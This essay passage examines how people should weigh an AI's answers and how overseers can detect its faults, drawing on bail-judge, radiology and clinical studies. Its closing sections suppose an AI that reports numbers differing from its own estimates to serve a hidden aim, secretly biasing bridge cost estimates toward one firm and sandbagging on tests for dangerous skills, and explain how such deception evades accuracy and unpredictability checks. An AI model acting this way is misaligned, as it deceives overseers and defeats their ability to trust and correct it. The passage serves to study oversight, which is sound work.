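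In a well-known objection to replacement, a doctor with an excellent record tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's opinion replaces all the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no reason left to reject it. Bokros answers that the patient can stop judging the doctor to be an authority on this claim, because he is more confident that 4,000 pills an hour would be harmful than that the doctor is an authority on it.

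A calculation shows why this is sensible. Suppose a slip produces such an instruction once in 100,000 prescriptions, while a patient really needs that dose once in ten billion. The odds are then 100,000 to 1 that the instruction is a slip, even though the doctor almost never makes one. The patient has used the instruction's content to decide whether the doctor's record applies to it, and he needed his own knowledge of pills to do so.

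### One reason among others

The rival to replacement is the total evidence view, which Christoph Jäger, Lackey and others defend. On this view, an authority's opinion is one weighty reason to combine with the reasons you already have.

You risk counting the same evidence twice, as you would by multiplying the odds from an AI and a market that both relied on the same news reports. If the AI has already used your reason correctly, that reason deserves no additional weight.

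The best estimate is always E[Y | G, f], the average outcome given what you know (G) and what the AI said (f). The total evidence view is right that this is the target, but neither it nor the replacement view is right in every case about how much your reasons should count. Replacement gives the same estimate when nothing you know would improve the AI's answer, and a worse one otherwise.

The stronger case for replacement is that, in practice, people may not be able to work out the best estimate. Suppose the physician does not know exactly how the home will affect the stay. Her reading of the effect equals the true effect plus an independent error with variance v. If she adds this reading to the formula's estimate, the mean squared error is 1 + v. The formula's error alone is 2, so her correction helps only if v is less than 1. If v is 3, she doubles the error to 4. Adding only a quarter of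 her reading would reduce the error to 1.75, but she would have to know how unreliable her reading was to choose that fraction. Someone who cannot judge this may do better to copy the formula, even though she has useful information. This defence depends on how well people combine their judgement with an AI's, which comparing their separate track records does not measure.

Lange rejects replacing one's own reasons with an AI's judgement. He points out that an AI's success may lead users to assume that it has already considered their reasons, especially when they cannot see how it reached its answer. They would be inferring that the AI meets the unpredictability standard because it meets the accuracy standard. He also worries that people who rely on the same systems for most of what they read may lose the means to notice errors, and that someone who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained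 output understands less than before. Bokros's model leaves out these last two drawbacks because it measures only accuracy.

Lange recommends deferring to a reliable AI by default, but withholding or reconsidering deference in any of four situations:

- the question is outside the area in which people have validated the AI
- there is evidence that it is biased or makes recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees
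- you have independent reasons that it plausibly did not consider

This is less different from replacement than it first appears, because you still follow the AI by default when none of the four conditions applies. Most of them are practical signs that the AI's error may be predictable, or that its record may not cover the case.

The third situation is too narrow, because a source can be useful without being comparably reliable. The records officer knew only the copying errors and predicted stays badly on her own, but she could correct the garbled formula. The fourth is too broad if any new fact is enough to suspend deference. The physician may know the colour of a patient's car, which the formula did not include, but that gives her no reason to change the estimate.

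Lange suggests that a user with new evidence could give it to the AI and ask for a new answer. If the physician enters the missing nursing-home bed and the estimate rises from six days to nine, she learns that the first estimate had not allowed for it and how much it changes the AI's answer. If the estimate stays at six, the AI may already have inferred the delay from something else in the file, or it may be unable to use what she entered. To tell which, she would need to see how accurate the AI had been for earlier patients with the same delay.

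## Which standard matters for overseeing an AI

A hospital that adopts an AI usually has someone oversee it. This person corrects individual answers and decides which cases the AI should not handle. They also watch for faults that recur across many answers and for signs that the AI is pursuing an aim other than the hospital's. How much each standard matters depends on which of these jobs the person is doing.

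| Job | What the overseer needs to know | Standard that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a single answer | Which way this answer is wrong | Unpredictability, once she has seen the answer |
| Deciding where not to use the AI | How large its errors are on each kind of case | Accuracy, one kind of case at a time |
| Noticing a systematic fault | Which way the errors lean in a group of cases | Unpredictability, group by group |
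| Noticing another aim | Whether the AI reports what it estimates, and why | Neither |

### Reversing an AI's answers

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A reviewer who would get only 700 right on her own reverses 50 of its answers. If 60 per cent of those 50 were wrong, she fixes 30 and spoils 20, and the total rises to 910. If 40 per cent were wrong, she fixes 20 and spoils 30, and the total falls to 890. Her changes raise the total if more than half of the answers she reverses were wrong, regardless of her own score.

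The reviewer who lowers the total to 890 still knows something useful, because she found 20 errors in the 50 answers she picked, and a random pick of 50 would contain about five. But she acts as if her doubts were stronger than they are. If she sent the 50 cases for conclusive laboratory tests instead of reversing the AI's answers, the total would rise to 920.

The more accurate the AI is, the better a reviewer must be at telling its wrong answers from its right ones to improve the total. The reviewer who raises the total to 910 objects to 30 of the AI's 100 wrong answers and 20 of its 900 right ones. Suppose the hospital buys a better AI that gets 990 right, and she objects to wrong and right answers at the same rates as before. With only 10 wrong answers to find, she fixes three and spoils 22 right ones, so the total falls from 990 to 971.

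This calculation weights both kinds of error equally. Suppose instead that missing a disease is four times as bad as treating a healthy person. When the AI says a patient is healthy, reversing its answer then does more good than harm on average if the chance of disease is above 20 per cent, the point at which the expected harms are equal (4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8). If all her reversals were of this kind, the reviewer who is right 40 per cent of the time would do more good than harm, but a hospital that judged her by accuracy alone would stop her from making them.

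### Judges who override an algorithm

American bail judges are supposed to release most defendants before trial while limiting misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. In many courts, an algorithm estimates the risk of misconduct and recommends release or detention, and the judge may override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether the overrides helped in a large mid-Atlantic city. Their data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

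A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if she predicts it well. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. But the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released.

Courts in the city assign cases to judges more or less at random, which helps to get around this problem. Suppose that among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80 per cent see misconduct in 12 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see it in 14 per cent. Since the judges handle similar defendants, extending a straight line through these figures suggests that a judge who released everyone would see misconduct in 16 per cent. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated in this way for a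 wide range of risk scores. Their results depend on these extrapolations, but other methods, including one that extrapolated less and gave only bounds, led to similar conclusions.

The overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. So the algorithm beats the typical judge but fails the unpredictability standard relative to roughly one judge in ten.

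Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar files, which suggests that they differed in how they used information outside the file. To check this, the researchers trained a second algorithm to predict each judge's decisions from the file alone. This imitation uses the file as the judge does but leaves out everything else she noticed in court. The better judges did better than their imitations, so the other things they noticed were helping them, while the worse judges did worse than theirs.

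Some of what misled the worse judges is identifiable. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They detained more low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey about when they impose monetary bail, they gave far more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and money.

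A court that banned overrides would lower misconduct on average but lose what its best judges know. To keep only the good overrides, it would have to identify those judges. They resemble their colleagues in demographics, politics and years of experience, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The court would therefore need a record of each judge's overrides that is long enough to tell skill from luck.

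Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed despite this pressure from voters.

Results from other fields are mostly unfavourable too. Angelova and colleagues report that Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees, and that Abaluck and colleagues found no measurable justification for most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that physicians and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do. That may be because they know something the guidelines leave out.

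An overseer who lets an answer stand does not necessarily agree with it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent, apart from any effect of the prediction itself. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge can presumably defend a release that went wrong more easily if the algorithm advised it. A low rate of overrides is therefore weak evidence that judges saw nothing to correct.

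### Having information and using it well

Radiologists have both an AI's prediction and information that the AI lacks, such as the patient's history, so they could in principle outperform either source alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied what professional radiologists could see. They found that contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but that the AI's predictions did not improve it on average.

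The researchers trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own information. The second mistake led them to count shared evidence twice, since the radiologist and the AI may both have been reacting to the same shadow on the image.

Giving an AI too little weight can cancel the whole benefit of private information. In the earlier example, the calibrated formula that reads the medical file has a mean squared error of 2, and the physician who knows about the patient's home has one of 5. Adding their two estimates of how far the stay will depart from the average gives an error of 1. If she adds only half of the formula's estimate to her own, she leaves half of the medical effect unexplained, and the error is 0.25 × 4 + 1 = 2. That is better than her unaided 5 but the same as the formula's error without her,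 so someone who looked only at the final scores might conclude that she knew nothing useful.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of such experiments. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 measured effects. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan reports that combinations were more promising for creating content and for tasks where people outperformed the AI. Where the AI was better, leaving the final decision to people tended to worsen the results. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time.

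The meta-analysis uses a demanding comparison. If a physician's score rises from 60 to 75 with an AI's help, the result counts as a failure because the AI alone scores 80, even though her patients are better off. This is still the right comparison for a hospital that could use the AI alone. But, as with benchmarks, people can contribute little when an experiment shows them only what the AI was given. The AI systems studied also date from 2023 or earlier.

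Language models have since given doctors a much stronger assistant. In a randomised trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Physicians who could use GPT-4 barely outperformed those with conventional resources, with median scores of 76 and 74 per cent, even though the model alone scored about 16 points above the conventional group.

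A second trial by the same group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested 92 physicians on how to manage patients after diagnosis, when several courses of action may be reasonable. Physicians who had the model scored 6.5 points higher than those who didn't, and about the same as the model alone. So the physicians benefited from the model this time, but there was still no sign that they improved on its answers.

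Neither trial could show much effect from private information, because everything about each patient was written down. The trials show how well doctors use an AI's knowledge, but not how well an AI would do without the doctors' knowledge.

### Deciding where not to use the AI

An overseer can also help without judging any single answer, as long as she can recognise the kind of case the AI often gets wrong. Suppose the AI's 900 correct answers in 1,000 cases consist of 770 in 800 ordinary cases and 130 in 200 cases with blurred scans. The reviewer would get 70 per cent of either kind right. If the hospital gives her the blurred scans, she gets 140 of them right and the total rises to 910. She would add the same 10 correct answers by reversing 50 of the AI's answers, if 60 per cent of the reversals were justified.

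For this job she needs to know the size of the AI's errors, but not their direction. The AI may meet the unpredictability standard even on the cases she takes away from it. For example, the physician knew how large the formula's error would be for the patient awaiting a biopsy result, but not its direction. If someone at the hospital could find out the biopsy result early, this would be the patient to send to them.

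Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing work in this way. They conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome their two mistakes, the best arrangement gives each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol also called for a clear separation of roles. Rajpurkar is one of Agarwal's co-authors, so this support is not quite independent.

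Separating roles works only if someone can predict which cases the AI will get wrong. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat this as a research subject of its own and argue that developers should prioritise being able to anticipate how well and how safely a system will perform over performance itself. "Predictable" here means that one can say in advance whether an answer will be valid. Knowing that 35 per cent of the answers on blurred scans will be wrong makes an AI more predictable in this sense without improving its accuracy.

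Their later paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), tested three families of language models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models did better on questions that people found easy. But even the larger and more refined models made errors in every range of easy questions, and in each range human checkers missed some of those errors. These models were also less likely than earlier ones to decline a question, and gave plausible wrong answers instead. An overseer who handled the hard questions herself and left the easy ones to the model would therefore have missed some of its errors.

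People may also misjudge where a model is strong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people revise their view of a model, or of another person, after seeing it get a question right or wrong. Someone who can answer a hard physics question can normally do simple arithmetic, and people make the same inference about language models, where it is less reliable. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because success on other questions had made people overconfident in them.

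This is a serious problem for overseers who rely on the accuracy standard. As an AI's average score rises, the range of cases people hand over to it can grow faster than the range it handles well. The models in both studies are now old, and today's models make fewer errors on the same questions, but those errors are not necessarily easier to foresee. Hardly anyone would have predicted from KataGo's record that rings of stones could beat it.

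### The use of a known bias

An overseer may be better off with a less accurate AI whose errors are predictable. Suppose two AIs estimate the load a beam can bear, and an engineer must never exceed the true limit. The first AI's estimate is always 10 to 20 per cent too high. The second AI's estimate is anywhere from 20 per cent too low to 20 per cent too high, with every value equally likely, so it is right on average. The second AI has the smaller mean squared error, but nobody can predict the direction of its errors.

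The engineer has to divide either AI's estimate by 1.2 to be safe. She then uses between 92 and 100 per cent of each beam's true strength with the first AI, but between 67 and 100 per cent with the second, which wastes a good deal of steel. The first AI is more useful to her, even though it loses on both standards, because its errors fall within a narrow, known range.

This advantage lasts only as long as the bias does. If the developers remove the first AI's bias without telling her, she will go on dividing by 1.2 and waste steel. If the bias grows to 30 per cent, her beams may fail. Developers also tend to repair the errors they can predict, so the errors left in a mature system are mostly those that nobody predicted. The system is more accurate than its predecessors, but its overseer has fewer known faults to check for.

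Checking the direction of errors is also a quick way to notice that something has gone wrong. Suppose the residuals of a hospital's formula are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of four days, and a software update makes every estimate one day too low. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of this size in the average residual at the usual level of significance, an auditor needs

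n = (2.8 × 4 / 1)², or about 125 patients.

If she watches the mean squared error instead, she has to detect a rise from 16 to 17. Squared residuals vary so much from patient to patient that she would need roughly 4,000 patients to do so. The accuracy standard is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of fault, though it works better for faults that have no direction, such as copying errors that scatter the estimates more widely.

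An overseer with some idea of where the fault lies can detect it with fewer patients, even if she is no better than the formula at estimating anyone's stay. If the update affects only the one patient in ten who was transferred from another hospital, the average residual across all patients moves by just a tenth of a day, and detecting that takes about 12,500 patients. If she suspects that the fault affects transferred patients, she needs only about 125 of them, which means waiting for about 1,250 patients in all.

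### Whether efficiency matters for safety

If an AI met the unpredictability standard relative to everybody, its overseers would not have these tools, because nobody could identify a group of cases in which it tended to err in the same direction. Commenters on Yudkowsky's definition of efficiency on Arbital disagree about how much this matters for safety.

A surviving copy of the site omits the commenters' names. The critic is very probably Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), and the defender is very probably Yudkowsky himself. The critic refers to "many of our disagreements about safety", and the two argued under their own names elsewhere on the site in December 2015, in a thread begun by Christiano (2015).

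The critic has seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on epistemic efficiency. He thinks that neither the safety problem nor an AI's economic value changes in kind when the AI becomes smarter than people in every way. He accepts this as a fundamental threshold only for "how hard it is for humans to do anything useful". He also says that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, presumably because one can then stop worrying about honest mistakes. As a first step, he is willing to assume that an AI is efficient relative to an average college graduate.

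The defender replies that efficiency is very plausible given enough cognitive power, and that it refutes a common kind of argument. If someone predicts that an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible would follow some plan, and a listener can think of another plan that would make more, the listener should doubt the prediction, just as a chess spectator should doubt that she has found a better move than a strong engine. Stories in which a very capable AI fails because it overlooks something obvious to its human opponents are suspect for the same reason.

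The defender also uses efficiency to distinguish superintelligences from companies, which people sometimes call superintelligent. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* grants that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could. But an outsider can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, and companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

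This example also supports the critic's case. A company can design aircraft far better than any individual, and can do a great deal of good or harm, without being efficient. A Go program that beats champions but falls for a trick is likewise powerful without being efficient. If a powerful system can still have flaws that people can see, then a safety argument that applies only once a system is fully efficient comes too late. The defender partly concedes this, writing that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

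For correcting single answers, though, only the critic's exception matters. A reviewer whose knowledge never improves on the AI's answers cannot correct them, however conscientious she is. Reviewers reach this point at different times. The bail algorithm may already be efficient relative to some judges, while one in ten can still correct it. A hospital could lose its last useful reviewer of X-rays years before its last useful reviewer of discharge plans, and it would notice neither loss unless it kept count of the reviewers' reversals.

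### What an AI estimates and what it reports

Even if an AI meets both standards, its overseers may not know what it is trying to achieve, because instrumental efficiency is defined by how good an agent's strategy is "under its own preferences". For example, an AI that is efficient at making paperclips chooses well for someone who wants paperclips.

Whether great ability makes good aims more likely is a separate question. In the 2015 thread, Yudkowsky was about 99 per cent confident of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any aim can go with almost any level of intelligence. Christiano thought this much too confident, but he would call it "very likely" that an AI with an arbitrary aim could think at least half as efficiently as the best possible AI, which is a weaker claim. On either view, inferring an AI's aims from its record would be rash.

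The record consists of a system's reports, while both standards were defined for its estimates. For a formula these are the same, because it has no estimate apart from its output. But an AI that can work out one number and report another may have a reason to do so if the report affects what people do next.

A few deliberately false answers would be very hard to detect from an AI's average accuracy. Suppose an AI could answer 900 of 1,000 cases correctly but deliberately gives wrong answers in ten of those 900 because they matter to some other aim. Its score falls to 890, but the score of an honest AI of the same ability would vary by nine or ten from one set of 1,000 cases to the next. An auditor who checks 100 of the cases at random can expect to find eleven wrong answers, one of them deliberate, and nothing about that answer itself would distinguish it from the honest mistakes.

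The unpredictability standard does not detect this either, and may make the AI look better than it is. Suppose an AI estimates the cost of repairing bridges and secretly favours one building firm. It reports £10,000 less than it expects for the half of the bridges where this firm would get the work, so that the city approves the repair, and £10,000 more for the other half. The residuals average zero. An engineer who doesn't know which firm would get which bridge cannot predict whether a report will be too high or too low, so the AI meets the standard relative to her. But the AI could have predicted all of these errors, because it introduced them deliberately.

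If she comes to suspect the firm, she can group the bridges by who would get the work, and she will find average residuals of +£10,000 in one group and −£10,000 in the other. Checking for errors that lean in a particular direction is therefore a good way to test a specific suspicion about an AI's aim. It does not help her much in forming the suspicion, and a clean result applies only to the aims she thought of.

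An AI's reports can also make it look less capable than it is. A system that deliberately gives wrong answers when tested for a dangerous skill will fail the accuracy standard even if it has the skill. A low score is then weak evidence that the system lacks the skill.

An overseer who doesn't know the truth can sometimes still check an AI's reports against its actions. If an AI reports that a patient will stay for six days but books the bed for nine, either the report or the booking probably doesn't reflect its real estimate. An AI that expected this check could book the bed for only six days, but its plan for the ward would then fail on the seventh day, when the patient still needed the bed.
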